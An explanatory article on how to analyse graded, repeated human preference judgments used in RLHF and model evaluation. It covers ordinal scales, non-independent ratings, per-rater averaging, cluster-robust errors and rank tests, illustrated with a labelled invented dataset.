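# Statistical analysis of graded, repeated preference judgments in AI alignment studies

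## What raters are asked, and why their answers are linked

Graded preference judgments are answers to questions of the form "which of these two responses is better, and by how much?" Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, collect them in large numbers. A paid worker reads a prompt and two responses to it written by language models, picks a grade such as "A much better" or "B slightly better", then moves on to the next prompt. Companies train models on these answers, and researchers use them to decide whether a new model is better than an old one.

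Two features of the data complicate the statistics. The grades are ordered words with no measured distance between them, and the answers are linked because each person gives many of them and many people judge the same prompt.

Much of the demand for preference judgments comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards responses that people prefer. Developers collect these judgments because nobody can write what people want from a chatbot as a formula to maximise. *Preference Data*, a textbook chapter by Lambert, gives the usual reason for asking for comparisons, which is that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Both responses in a comparison can still be wrong, because the preferred one only has to seem better than the other.

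### Response formats

An item is a prompt with two responses, and a rater (also called a "participant" or "annotator") is the person who judges it. In the simplest format, the rater only picks the response they prefer. In graded formats, the rater also indicates how strongly they prefer it.

A typical five-point scale comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether an assistant should use what it has stored about a user. Each rater saw two responses to a query from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to personal memories and one without. The choices were "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support conversations, also uses a five-point scale, with 15 raters for each comparison.

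Other scales have no midpoint. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons in which raters marked Response 1 as much better (−3), better (−2) or slightly better (−1), or Response 2 as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). They could not choose 0, though a separate code let them reject both responses as invalid. Some early RLHF work used scales of up to eight points, again an even number so that raters could not declare a tie.

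The memory study has some evidence that the extra detail is worth having. Ten of its raters came back after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same response again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first said "much better", and in 17 of the 29 where they had said "slightly better". The sample is small, but it makes sense that stronger preferences would be more stable. Developers often discard this information anyway. Lambert notes that even the eight-point answers were reduced to a win or loss before anyone trained a model on them.

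### Grades as numbers

Grades of this kind are ordinal data, meaning that their order is known but the distances between them are not. A researcher who codes the five answers as −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 and takes a mean assumes that the step from "about the same" to "slightly better" is the same size as the step from "slightly better" to "much better". Means, t-tests and ordinary linear regressions all rely on this assumption, and statisticians call them metric methods. Statisticians disagree about how often the assumption leads to wrong answers.

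Spacing can slip in without anyone choosing it. On the HelpSteer3 scale, moving from a slight preference for one response to a slight preference for the other counts as two units, because 0 is missing, while every other step counts as one. Wang and colleagues then kept the three grades per sample that agreed best, dropped the sample if those three lay more than two points apart, and rounded the average of the rest to a whole number. Zeros now appear in the data. Under these rules there is only one way to get one: two raters slightly prefer one response and the third slightly prefers the other, as with −1, 1 and 1, which average 0.33. So every "tie" in the processed data is a two-to-one split among people who had no tie to choose. (The team released these samples but did not train its reward models on them.)

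The same assumption appears in training methods. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) separates the direction of a preference from its strength and treats the strength as ordinal. But training still requires a numeric margin by which the preferred response should lead. By default, strength 1 gets a margin of 1, strength 2 gets a margin of 2, and so on.

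A grade may also not mean the same thing in every group of raters. In HelpSteer3, grades for the general, science and coding comparisons cluster near −2 and +2, while grades for the multilingual ones peak near 0. One company supplied the raters for the first three sets, and another supplied the multilingual raters. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the responses closer together, but the grades alone don't show which explanation is right.

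Raters see "A" and "B", or "Response 1" and "Response 2", but the researcher wants to compare the new model with the old one. If a coin flip decides which model appears on the left, as it should, a grade of −2 by screen position favours the new model in some rows and the old model in others. Averaging these grades cancels out a real preference. The researcher should therefore first flip signs where needed so that a positive grade always favours the same model. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally try out models, follows this convention by reporting every win rate for the first model named.

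Position codes can show whether raters favoured one side of the screen. The mean grade in HelpSteer3 is −0.003, with a standard deviation of 1.950, and Wang and colleagues read this as a sign that raters barely favoured either side. This mean does not show how the 17 models that wrote the responses compare in quality.

### An invented dataset

In the invented example used below, six raters, R1 to R6, compare a new model with an old one on the same four prompts. Grades run from −2 (old model much better) through 0 (about the same) to +2 (new model much better). A positive grade always favors the new model, whichever side of the screen that model was on.

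| Rater | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Rater's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.75 |
| R2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| R3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1.25 |
| R4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | 0.00 |
| R5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.50 |
| R6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 |
| Prompt's mean | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | −1.00 | 0.54 |

Fifteen of the 24 answers favour the new model, five favour the old one and four are ties. The mean is 0.54, a bit more than halfway from "about the same" to "slightly better". Could chance produce a mean like that if the two models were equally good?

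The quickest way to an answer is to put all 24 grades in one column and run a one-sample t-test. The test compares the mean with its standard error, which is roughly how far a mean of that many answers tends to stray by chance. The 24 grades have a standard deviation of 1.10. Dividing by the square root of 24 gives a standard error of 0.225, and so

t = 0.542 / 0.225 = 2.41, with 24 − 1 = 23 degrees of freedom,

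which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025. Many papers would print that as a significant win for the new model.

### What the p-value means

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, define the p-value as the probability that a test statistic would be at least as large as the one observed if every assumption behind the calculation were correct. One of those assumptions is the null hypothesis, here that the two models are equal on average. If all the assumptions held, about one study in 40 would produce a t-value at least this far from zero in either direction.

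The p-value is calculated on the assumption that the models are level, so it can't be the probability that they are, though people often read it that way.

Researchers customarily reject the null hypothesis when p is at or below 0.05. If they reject it and the models really are level, they have a false positive. Over very many studies of truly level models, with all assumptions met, about one in 20 would give a false positive. Power is the probability, worked out before the study, that the test will detect a difference of a stated size if that difference exists. Greenland and colleagues point out that if two studies of a real effect each have 80% power, both will reach significance only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and about a third of the time one will reach significance and the other will not, which a reader would probably call contradictory.

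The definition refers to "every assumption", so a small p-value indicates that the data fit badly with all the assumptions taken together, and the null hypothesis is only one of them. Another is that the 24 answers are independent, meaning that once the average is known, no answer helps to predict any other.

That assumption is false here. All six raters preferred the new model on prompt 1, while on prompt 4 five preferred the old model and none preferred the new one. Someone who knows which prompt a grade belongs to can therefore make a good guess at its sign. R3 also gave the highest grade, or tied for it, on all four prompts.

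### Crossed designs and the count of answers

When raters each judge several items and items each get several raters, the design is crossed. Every answer is then linked to the same person's other answers and to other people's answers about the same item. In *Nutri-Score and Nutrition Facts Panel through the Eyes of the Consumer*, a study of food labels, all 398 participants judged the same 20 products, and the paper describes the result as a twofold violation of independence.

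Feedback datasets differ in how fully raters and items are crossed. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 judgments on each of 10 response pairs for each of 50 prompts, so the 12,500 answers cover only 500 pairs and 50 prompts. In the memory study, no two raters shared an item because the queries came from each rater's own history. But its 821 usable judgments came from 87 people, a little over nine each on average, so answers from the same rater are still linked.

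Treating linked observations as independent is called pseudoreplication, and it is common well outside AI. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) found it in 12% of the papers in a single issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%, which gave too little detail to tell. *The roles, challenges, and merits of the p value* gives the example of a researcher who takes three blood samples from each of ten patients and analyses them as 30 independent results. The extra samples help show how consistent the measuring machine is, but they don't increase the number of patients.

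The invented study can go wrong in this way. Suppose the six raters come back the next day, see the same four prompts and give exactly the same grades. There are now 48 grades, and the mean is still 0.54. The pooled t-test gives t = 3.44 and a p-value of about 0.001, some 20 times smaller than with the first day's grades alone, although the repeated grades add no information about other raters or other prompts.

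A standard formula puts a size on the problem. If N answers to the same item have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent answers. With ρ at 0 the formula returns N. With ρ at 1 it returns 1, however many people answer. For anything in between there is a ceiling of 1/ρ, which no number of extra answers can break through. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applied it to language models that rated the same item over and over, and found that ten ratings were worth between one and two independent ones. Repeated queries to a model are surely more alike than answers from different people, so nobody should carry that figure over to human raters. The arithmetic is the same, though.

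In the invented data, the correlation between answers to the same prompt is about 0.77. Six answers to one prompt therefore carry about as much information as 1.2 independent answers, and all 24 carry about as much as five. These figures are rough because the data cover only four prompts.

### Which raters and which prompts the claim is about

Whether "about five" is the right count depends on the study's estimand, the quantity that its analysis is supposed to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* asks researchers to state theirs in precise terms that exist outside any statistical model. "Is the new model better?" isn't precise enough. A researcher could instead specify the mean grade that all the workers on this crowdsourcing site would give on these four prompts, or the mean grade they would give on all the prompts that users send. The share of raters who prefer the new model is another possible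 estimand, and it needs no assumption about the spacing between grades.

*Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes a related point with mice. Repeated measurements on one mouse resemble each other because they share its genes, age and surroundings. Ignoring this can raise the false positive rate if researchers want to draw conclusions about a population larger than that mouse.

Statisticians build the choice into a model by classifying its variables as fixed or random effects. Brysbaert and Debeer (2025), in *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, describe fixed effects as the variables that researchers manipulate because they are interested in those particular levels. In the invented study, the fixed effect is the contrast between the new model and the old one, which appears as the average grade. Random effects also influence the data, but the researcher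 makes no predictions about them individually. For example, R3 is generous to the new model and R4 is not, for unknown reasons, and the analysis treats both raters as draws from a larger population. *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, a paper on reasoning experiments, applies the same idea to test material. A psychologist who tests people on a few syllogisms usually wants to draw conclusions about syllogisms in general, and so should treat those few as a sample too. Researchers disagree about whether prompts should always be treated this way.

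The pooled t-test ignores both kinds of link. It would suit a study in which 24 different people each judged a different prompt. With six people and four prompts, the error it makes depends on the quantity being estimated.

For the narrow case, new raters on these same four prompts, the pooled standard error is too large, which reduces the test's power. About three quarters of the variation in the table lies between prompts. The test treats all of it as chance, although a repeat of the study would use the same prompts and the gaps between them would be much the same. The test also uses 23 degrees of freedom, which is too many for six raters and makes it too lenient. The two errors happen to partly cancel.

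The standard error is too small for the broad estimand, which covers new raters and new prompts. The links between answers to the same prompt are enough by themselves to make it too small by a factor of a little over two. A researcher who relied on it would report false positives far more often than one time in 20.

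## The case for averaging each participant's answers

The most conventional remedy for linked answers is to average each rater's grades and run an ordinary test on the averages, so that each rater counts once. The reasoning is that raters work separately, so although R3's four grades resemble one another, R3's average doesn't help predict R4's.

McNabb and Murayama (2021), in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*, call averaging each participant's answers the summary-statistics approach. They defended it because many neuroscientists had come to believe that the only proper way to analyse nested data was with mixed models, which fit all the answers at once with random effects for people.

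### The test on six rater means

The first step is to average each rater's grades. The second is a one-sample t-test on the averages. With n raters, whose means are m₁ to mₙ and whose overall mean is m̄,

s² = Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² / (n − 1), SE = s / √n, t = m̄ / SE, with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

In the invented study the six means are 0.75, 0.25, 1.25, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0.542 and their standard deviation is 0.431, so the standard error is 0.431 / √6 = 0.176 and

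t = 0.542 / 0.176 = 3.08, with 5 degrees of freedom,

which gives a p-value of about 0.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, or from almost no preference to a full "slightly better".

The pooled test (t = 2.41) gave nearly the same p-value only because its two errors partly cancelled. Averaging corrects both errors, lowering the standard error from 0.225 to 0.176 and raising the t needed for significance from 2.07 to 2.57.

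Averaging also deals with the raters who came back the next day and repeated themselves: their 48 grades produce the same six means, so t stays at 3.08. New prompts would help, but only up to a point. If σ_b² is the variance between raters' true leanings and σ_w² the variance of one rater's answers around that leaning, the mean of k answers has a variance of

σ_b² + σ_w² / k.

Collecting more answers per person shrinks only the second term. The first term is the uncertainty that comes from differences between people, and reducing it requires more people.

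Averaging works only if the raters are independent, and whether they are depends on how the study was run. In the pilot for L2-Bench, a test of how well language models help to design language lessons, 39 postgraduates rated tasks in eight teams. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education*, describe the teams as the independent evaluators, so the sample size should be eight.

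### Why researchers choose it

Anyone with the table of grades can redo the calculation by hand, and a plot of six dots shows all the data the test uses. Researchers who preregister a study publish their analysis plan before they see the data, and here the plan fits in one sentence: "we will average each rater's grades and test the averages against zero, two-sided, at 0.05". A plan for a mixed model also has to list the random effects and state what the researchers will do if the software can't estimate one of them.

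A participant's mean answer can always be calculated, but fitting a mixed model often gives a singular fit, an estimate at the boundary of the possible values, typically a variance of zero. McNabb and Murayama simulated data that met every assumption of the mixed model. With few clusters (a cluster here is one rater's answers), more than 20% of the fits were singular when a tenth of the variance lay between clusters, compared with less than 0.7% when half of it did. Some analysts respond by dropping the random effect that caused the singular fit, which can raise the false positive rate if the effect was real.

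Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022), in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data*, reply that this problem comes from one way of fitting the models and that Bayesian fitting largely avoids it. That seems right, though analysts who use Bayesian fitting also have to state and defend their prior assumptions, which makes the analysis somewhat less simple.

McNabb and Murayama argue that averaging need not reduce statistical power. They point out that it is mathematically equivalent to using a mixed model when every cluster has the same number of observations. They simulated 12 clusters of ten observations each and got the same t from both methods, 2.68 in one design and 2.51 in another. Aarts and colleagues had earlier estimated from simulations that averaging reduces power by up to 40%. McNabb and Murayama traced that gap to a likelihood-ratio test that is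 too lenient with few clusters, so the mixed model detected more effects but also produced more false positives. The 40% was also a relative reduction, by which measure a drop in power from 8% to 7% is a 12.5% loss.

For graded comparisons, the equivalence needs a condition, as the invented data show. A mixed model with only a random intercept for each rater (a personal baseline) has no term for prompts, so it treats differences between prompts as noise. With that much noise, the means of six identical raters would have a variance of about 0.34, but the actual variance is 0.19. The model therefore estimates the variance between raters as zero (a singular fit), and t equals the pooled value of 2.41. If each prompt has a fixed effect, the model's test of the overall average gives a t of exactly 3.08 on 5 degrees of freedom.

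### Recent studies that average per rater

In *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026), listeners in three countries each completed five trials comparing clips from a fine-tuned music model with clips from its base model, on a 0–10 scale with 5 as neutral. Every main test uses participant means because the trials are nested within participants. Mixed models fitted to the individual trials serve as a check. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026), a reanalysis of public data, likewise compares models with t-tests on one paired difference per rater.

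The choice of unit can change what a paper reports. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) compares two versions of a program that turns opinions into vectors, scoring each by how often it ranks a statement matching a participant's preferences above a distractor. The difference between versions was significant in 5 of 11 datasets when tested on participants' accuracies, and in 10 of 11 when tested on individual answers. The paper attributes four of the non-significant results to low power in small groups, and cites the answer-level tests in support. Low power is a plausible explanation, since all four differences are in the same direction, but the answer-level tests are weaker evidence for it because they assume the answers are independent, which is in doubt. Across all 442 participants, the choice of unit hardly matters, since the average gain is 2 percentage points and the p-value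 is far below 0.001.

L2-Bench has the most explicit plan. Edgell and colleagues intended to recruit about 710 practitioners and compare professional groups, such as specialists and generalists, with a rank test on each rater's mean to keep the observations independent. They planned a mixed model with random effects for raters and items to test for differences between the benchmark's 12 teaching competencies. This split makes sense because a comparison between groups of people needs only one number per person, while a comparison between kinds of task needs the detail that a person's mean removes. They expected only about 45% power for a small-to-medium difference between competencies, and 68% to 92% for the group comparisons.

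The study as run was smaller, with 221 practitioners and 1,447 ratings. Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *L2-Bench*, again describe tests on per-rater means, but the published numbers don't fit that description. The test statistic, U, counts the pairs, one member from each group, in which the first group's member scored higher. With 73 external practitioners and 35 internal staff, U can be at most 73 × 35 = 2,555, but the reported U is 108,961. The test must have used far more than 108 values, most likely the individual ratings, in which case its p-value of 0.003 is too small.

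The confidence interval for the average authenticity rating, 4.38 to 4.46 on a five-point scale, also matches what 1,447 independent ratings would give. But differences between raters accounted for 27% of the variance in that measure. If everyone had given the same number of ratings, allowing for this would widen the interval to about 4.36 to 4.48, and unequal numbers would widen it further. The target was 4.0, so the conclusion that the average exceeded it still holds. However, the team had twice specified the right unit of analysis and appears to have tested the wrong one, which is a good argument for publishing the code along with the plan.

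### Raters who answer more, or more consistently

An unweighted average of rater means gives a rater with four answers the same weight as one with 30. Bloom and colleagues object that this overweights small clusters. Dowding and Haufe (2017), in *Powerful statistical inference for nested data using sufficient summary statistics*, call the unweighted average "naive" because it ignores how precisely each rater's mean is known.

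The objection is about power more than false positives. *Robust Inference on Income Inequality* (2021) draws on a result by Bakirov and Székely that the ordinary t-test stays valid for independent normal observations with different variances. But the loss of power can be large. *Permutation inference with a finite number of heterogeneous clusters* (2019) simulated comparisons between two sets of clusters with very unequal variances. A t-test on the cluster estimates kept false positives below 5%, but in one setting it detected a real difference only 7% of the time, compared with 50% for an adjusted permutation test.

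Dowding and Haufe weight each person's mean by the inverse of its variance, 1 / (σ_b² + σ_w² / k), where σ_b² is the variance between people, σ_w² is the variance within a person's answers, and k is the number of answers that person gave. In L2-Bench, the variance for authenticity was 0.158 between raters and 0.436 within them. Volunteers who gave one hour rated four items, and nobody could rate more than 30. The formula gives a 30-item rater about 1.5 times the weight of a four-item rater. Averaging the raters' means equally gives them the same weight, while pooling all the ratings gives the 30-item rater 7.5 times as much. So where raters really differ, the plain average of means is much closer to the ideal than the pooled average.

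Weighting can also cause problems. With few raters, the estimate of σ_b² is unreliable and p-values can be too small. Dowding and Haufe also warn that the weighted mean may be biased if people's effects are correlated with their variances. They advise checking for this and, if necessary, using equal weights or weights based on the number of answers. On a five-point scale the correlation is hard to avoid, because a rater whose mean is near +2 has little room to vary. Someone who answers +2 every time has an estimated within-rater variance of zero, so their mean appears perfectly precise. Weights based only on the number of answers avoid that problem, but if people who like the new model also volunteer for more prompts, such weights shift the result towards their preferences. Whether that is a bias depends on whether the estimand is the average over people or the average over answers.

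### Cluster-robust standard errors

Economists usually keep all the answers and repair the standard error. For a simple mean of N grades from n raters, the cluster-robust version is

SE² = n / (n − 1) × Σ(Rᵢ²) / N²,

where Rᵢ is the sum of rater i's residuals, each residual being a grade minus the overall mean. The pooled formula squares the residuals one at a time. Adding them up within each rater first means that a generous rater's deviations accumulate, as they should.

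The cluster-robust formula also gives 0.176 on the invented data. When all raters answer equally often, it reduces to the standard error of the rater means, so it is the same analysis as averaging each rater's answers. The two differ only when some raters answer more often than others, because the cluster-robust version keeps the pooled mean, which gives those raters more weight.

Averaging each participant's answers does not solve the problem of having few raters. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a practical guide, warns that tests based on n − 1 degrees of freedom are often not nearly conservative enough, especially with few clusters. Statisticians are still working on this problem, and *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) compares corrections in simulations with 50 clusters of unequal size. One alternative in the guide, from Ibragimov and Müller,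 is to compute an estimate within each cluster and run a t-test on the estimates. For a mean grade, this is the same as averaging each rater's answers.

This justification for averaging assumes large clusters, and four grades per rater are not many. With so few, the t-test depends on the rater means being roughly normal, or on having enough raters for that not to matter. Six raters are too few to check whether the means are roughly normal. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), with eight or nine participants, ran an exact permutation test alongside the t-test.

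### What happens to the prompts

Shuffling the four grades within each row of the invented table leaves every rater's mean and the t of 3.08 unchanged, but it can erase the pattern in which five of six raters preferred the old model on prompt 4. A reader who saw only the six means could not tell that the new model did worse on that prompt. Averaging also hides how much a single rater's answers vary. R4's mean of 0 comes from grades of 1, 0, 1 and −2, but four ties would have given the same mean.

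In the music study, the fine-tuned model's lead in Argentina and Italy came from clips meant to sound sweet or sour. For salty clips, listeners in all three countries were neutral or preferred the base model. The researchers found this only because they also averaged by participant and prompt, which adds little work to any per-rater analysis. Other studies average across raters instead. For example, *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) averages its raters' scores for each test case, which makes cases the sample.

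Neither weighting raters nor clustering by rater accounts for the correlation between different raters' answers to the same prompt. McNabb and Murayama accept this limit, excluding data with crossed random effects from their defence of averaging and recommending mixed models for such data. The p-value of 0.03 therefore applies only to new raters judging these four prompts, and it also assumes that the numbers assigned to the grades reflect the real distances between them.

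## The case for rank and sign tests

Raters report which response is better and choose a grade for how strongly they prefer it, but they don't say how far apart the grades are. Supporters of rank and sign tests therefore prefer to use only the direction of each preference and the order of the grades. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026), a paper on statistics in human–computer interaction (HCI), argues that five ordered levels could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41, so a conclusion shouldn't depend on which numbers the researcher picked.

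### The sign test

The sign test keeps the direction of each answer and discards its size. John Arbuthnot used it in 1710 on the births of boys and girls, according to *A Trinomial Test for Paired Data When There are Many Ties* (Bian, McAleer and Wong, 2010). If two models are equally preferred, each answer that isn't a tie is like a fair coin flip, so the number of wins for either model follows a binomial distribution with probability ½.

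In the invented data, 15 answers favour the new model and five favour the old one. If the answers were independent, p would be about 0.04, because 20 fair coins land at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. They aren't independent, so each rater should again count once. All six raters preferred the new model on more prompts than they preferred the old one (R4 by two to one). Six fair coins all land the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, which is the p-value. Renumbering the grades doesn't change it, as long as their order and the tie point stay the same.

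Most textbooks drop ties before counting. Some market researchers instead split the "no preference" answers evenly between the two products, an option described in the market-research magazine Quirk's. Splitting doesn't change the difference between the products' shares, but an ordinary binomial test on the split answers overstates its variance. If P₁ and P₂ are the shares preferring each product, and the products are equally popular, the variance of P₁ − P₂ is about (P₁ + P₂)/n, but the test uses 1/n. With 40% ties, that makes the standard error 29% too large.

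Bian and colleagues' trinomial test keeps ties as a third outcome and compares the gap between wins and losses with what chance would produce at the observed tie rate. They simulated samples of ten pairs in which, on average, 50% of pairs tied, 45% favoured one side and 5% favoured the other. The trinomial test detected the difference 53% of the time, compared with 35% for the sign test. Part of the gain arises because the sign test is too conservative in small samples. When the sides were truly level, it gave false positives only 1.3% of the time, against 3.3% for the trinomial test and a permitted 5%. Bian and colleagues also derive an advantage in large samples, but it is hard to see where that would come from, because once the researcher estimates the tie rate from the data, both tests reduce to the same statistic, (wins − losses) / √(wins + losses).

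How to treat a tie also depends on what people mean by it. Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, counts a tie as both a win and a loss, according to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). This takes a tie as evidence that the models are equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) tested this idea on three datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Rating systems that ignored draws when updating their scores predicted outcomes 1–3% better, so a draw may be better evidence about the prompt than about the models.

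### The Wilcoxon signed-rank test

The signed-rank test uses some of the information about strength. It starts from one value per independent unit, here each rater's mean, and drops any zeros. It then ranks the remaining values by absolute value, giving ties their average rank. The test statistic, W⁺, is the sum of the ranks of the positive values. If the values are symmetric around zero, each rank is equally likely to belong to a positive or a negative value, so counting the possible sign patterns gives an exact p-value.

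The signed-rank test drops R4 from the invented data because its mean is zero. The other five means get ranks 1 (R2), 2.5 and 2.5 (R5 and R6), 4 (R1) and 5 (R3). All are positive, so W⁺ is 15, the largest possible value. One of the 32 sign patterns gives 15 and one gives 0, so the two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. The t-test on the same means gave about 0.03.

With five non-zero values, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625. Consistent with this, Urbano (2026), in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test*, found that the test never rejected the null hypothesis in simulated samples of five. Pratt's alternative rule for zeros, described in documentation on R-universe, a site that hosts statistical packages, ranks the zeros with the other values before discarding them. It also gives 0.0625 here.

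With more raters, the signed-rank test loses little power compared with the t-test. *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) gives its relative efficiency as 3/π for normal data, so it needs about 105 observations to match a t-test on 100. The sign test would need about 157. With heavy-tailed data, the signed-rank test can be more powerful than the t-test.

Urbano's main objection is that the signed-rank test assumes symmetry. He simulated a skewed distribution with a mean of exactly zero and counted how often each test rejected at the 0.05 level. The t-test rejected 5.6% of the time with 50 observations and 5.2% with 500. The signed-rank test rejected 11.7% of the time with 50 observations, 62.9% with 500, and always with 5,000. More data make the problem worse because the test detects the skew itself. Someone who thinks mean grades are meaningless needn't call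 these rejections false positives, since the null hypothesis in Urbano's simulation is about a mean, but they then have to say what hypothesis the signed-rank test is testing.

### The rank-sum and Friedman tests

The rank-sum test, also called the Mann–Whitney test, compares two separate groups of people. It ranks everyone together, with ties sharing ranks, and adds up the ranks in one group. Suppose that R1 to R3 were experts and R4 to R6 were not. Pairing each expert with each non-expert gives nine pairs, and the expert has the higher mean in seven. The test assumes that all the values are independent, so each rater may contribute only one value. With three people in each group, even complete separation would give a p-value of 0.10.

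The Friedman test applies when the same raters judge three or more items. It ranks each rater's grades, with ties again sharing ranks. It then adds up the ranks for each item and checks whether the totals differ more than expected by chance. Ranking within raters removes differences in overall generosity, so R3's high grades don't distort the result, but the raters must still be independent of one another.

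Each invented rater compared only one pair of models, so we can use the Friedman test to check whether the prompts differ, but not which model is better. The prompts' rank totals are 21.5, 17.5, 15 and 6, and the p-value is about 0.002. Prompt 4 came last for every rater.

### Subtracting before ranking

Syiem and Velloso point out that some rank tests rely on more than order. They randomly sampled 100 papers that mentioned questionnaires or Likert scales from the 2024 CHI conference, the main HCI venue, and kept the 94 that analysed ordinal data. Among the papers that named their tests, the most common tests were these.

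| Test | Uses | Does arithmetic on the raw grades? |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned rank transform, including its follow-up contrasts | 93 | Yes |
| t-tests, paired and independent | 84 | Yes |
| Analysis of variance (ANOVA), all kinds | 71 | Yes |
| Kruskal–Wallis (a rank-sum test for three or more groups) | 70 | No |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | 61 | Yes |
| Friedman | 56 | No |
| Wilcoxon rank-sum | 34 | No |

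Of the 527 classified tests, 319 assume that the distances between grades are meaningful. These are the 165 parametric tests and 154 of the 362 nonparametric tests. Those 154 were signed-rank tests or aligned rank transforms, which subtract grades before ranking them. Researchers who began with a Friedman test most often followed it with signed-rank tests, which brought back the assumption that the Friedman test avoids. The sign test doesn't appear among the named tests.

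*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), on search engines, makes the same distinction, treating the sign, rank-sum and Friedman tests as suitable for ordinal data but not the signed-rank test. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, is less critical of the signed-rank test. It notes that the test gives larger differences more weight but ignores how much larger they are.

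The objection applies to the usual HCI study, in which each participant rates two systems separately. If one participant rates the systems 2 and 3 and another rates them 4 and 5, the signed-rank test treats the two differences as equal. To avoid this, Kornbrot (1990), in *The rank difference test*, proposed ranking all the ratings together before subtracting the ranks.

A graded comparison is different because the rater compares the two responses directly. Ranking these judgments by strength requires only that "much better" is stronger than "slightly better", and that "A much better" is as strong as "B much better". Recoding ±2 as ±5 does not change any ranks. So if each rater judged a single prompt, the objection would mostly not apply.

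The dependence on spacing returns when several answers from the same rater are averaged. R4's mean is zero only because one "much better" for the old model cancels two "slightly betters" for the new one. If "much better" counts as 1.5, R4's mean favours the new model and the signed-rank p-value falls to 0.031. If it counts as 3, the mean favours the old model and the p-value rises to 0.094. The t-test's p-value moves from 0.013 to 0.062 over the same range, so ranking the means does little to reduce the dependence on spacing. The sign test on each rater's wins and losses gives a p-value of 0.031 throughout this range.

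### The aligned rank transform

The aligned rank transform (ART) exists because the classic rank tests handle only one factor at a time, according to its developers' *ARTool* page at the University of Washington. A researcher may want to know whether the new model's lead depends on both prompt type and response length. To test each effect, ART estimates the other effects from averages of the raw data, subtracts them, ranks what is left and runs an ordinary ANOVA on the ranks.

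In *An Aligned Rank Transform Procedure for Multifactor Contrast Tests*, Elkin and colleagues (2021) tested their version of the method on 72,000 simulated datasets and found false positive rates near 5% for every distribution except the Cauchy, which has extreme tails. All of these distributions were continuous. In *The illusory promise of the Aligned Rank Transform*, Tsandilas and Casiez also tested scales with five, seven and 11 levels. In one example, 12 simulated participants rated 12 tasks on a five-point scale, and neither the task's difficulty nor the technique used had a real effect. ART gave p-values of 0.0011 and 0.00016 for the two effects. Every other method they tried, including the Friedman test and an ANOVA on the raw grades, gave p-values of at least 0.18 for both.

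Their simulations, with 5,000 runs per setting, support what the single example suggested. ART's false positive rate on ordinal data grew with the sample size even when no factor had an effect, while the plain ANOVA's rate stayed close to 5%. A researcher who switches from ANOVA to ART to avoid treating five grades as numbers is probably worse off.

### Trade-offs between grades

The statistician Thomas Lumley raises a deeper objection, which also applies to the rank-sum test. In *Ordinal data* (2025), a post on his blog notstatschat, he argues that ranks are themselves numerical scores and that rank tests do arithmetic on them. If only the order of the grades counts, one set of answers beats another only when it is ahead at every cut-point on the scale. Otherwise, the result depends on how the analyst weighs one grade against another.

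Suppose a new model is slightly better on two thirds of prompts and much worse on the rest, with a mean grade of zero, and each prompt goes to a different rater. In a large sample, the sign test favours the new model because it wins more often, while the signed-rank test favours the old one because its wins have higher ranks. A researcher who picks either test is also choosing, perhaps without noticing, how many slight improvements make up for one bad failure.

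Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items*, imagine asking 100 Marines and 100 students how often they feel sad. In one scenario, the students are sadder at every cut-point. In the other, more Marines than students are never sad, but more Marines are also always sad. A random student is sadder than a random Marine with probability 0.60 in the first scenario and 0.63 in the second, counting ties as half. The rank-sum test therefore gives a slightly larger effect in the second scenario, where neither group is sadder at every cut-point.

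Lumley accepts rank tests where there is good reason to expect a consistent order. In *Ordinal data, metadata, and models*, also on notstatschat, he notes that Wilcoxon was a chemist comparing fly sprays, and a better spray plausibly kills more flies consistently. Researchers can check for such an order in preference data by counting wins. In the invented grades taken together, the new model wins 15 to five overall and four to one among the "much better" answers, so any scoring that treats the two models alike would put it ahead. R4's grades show no such order, which is why that rater's leaning changed with the coding.

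### Win rates and rankings of models

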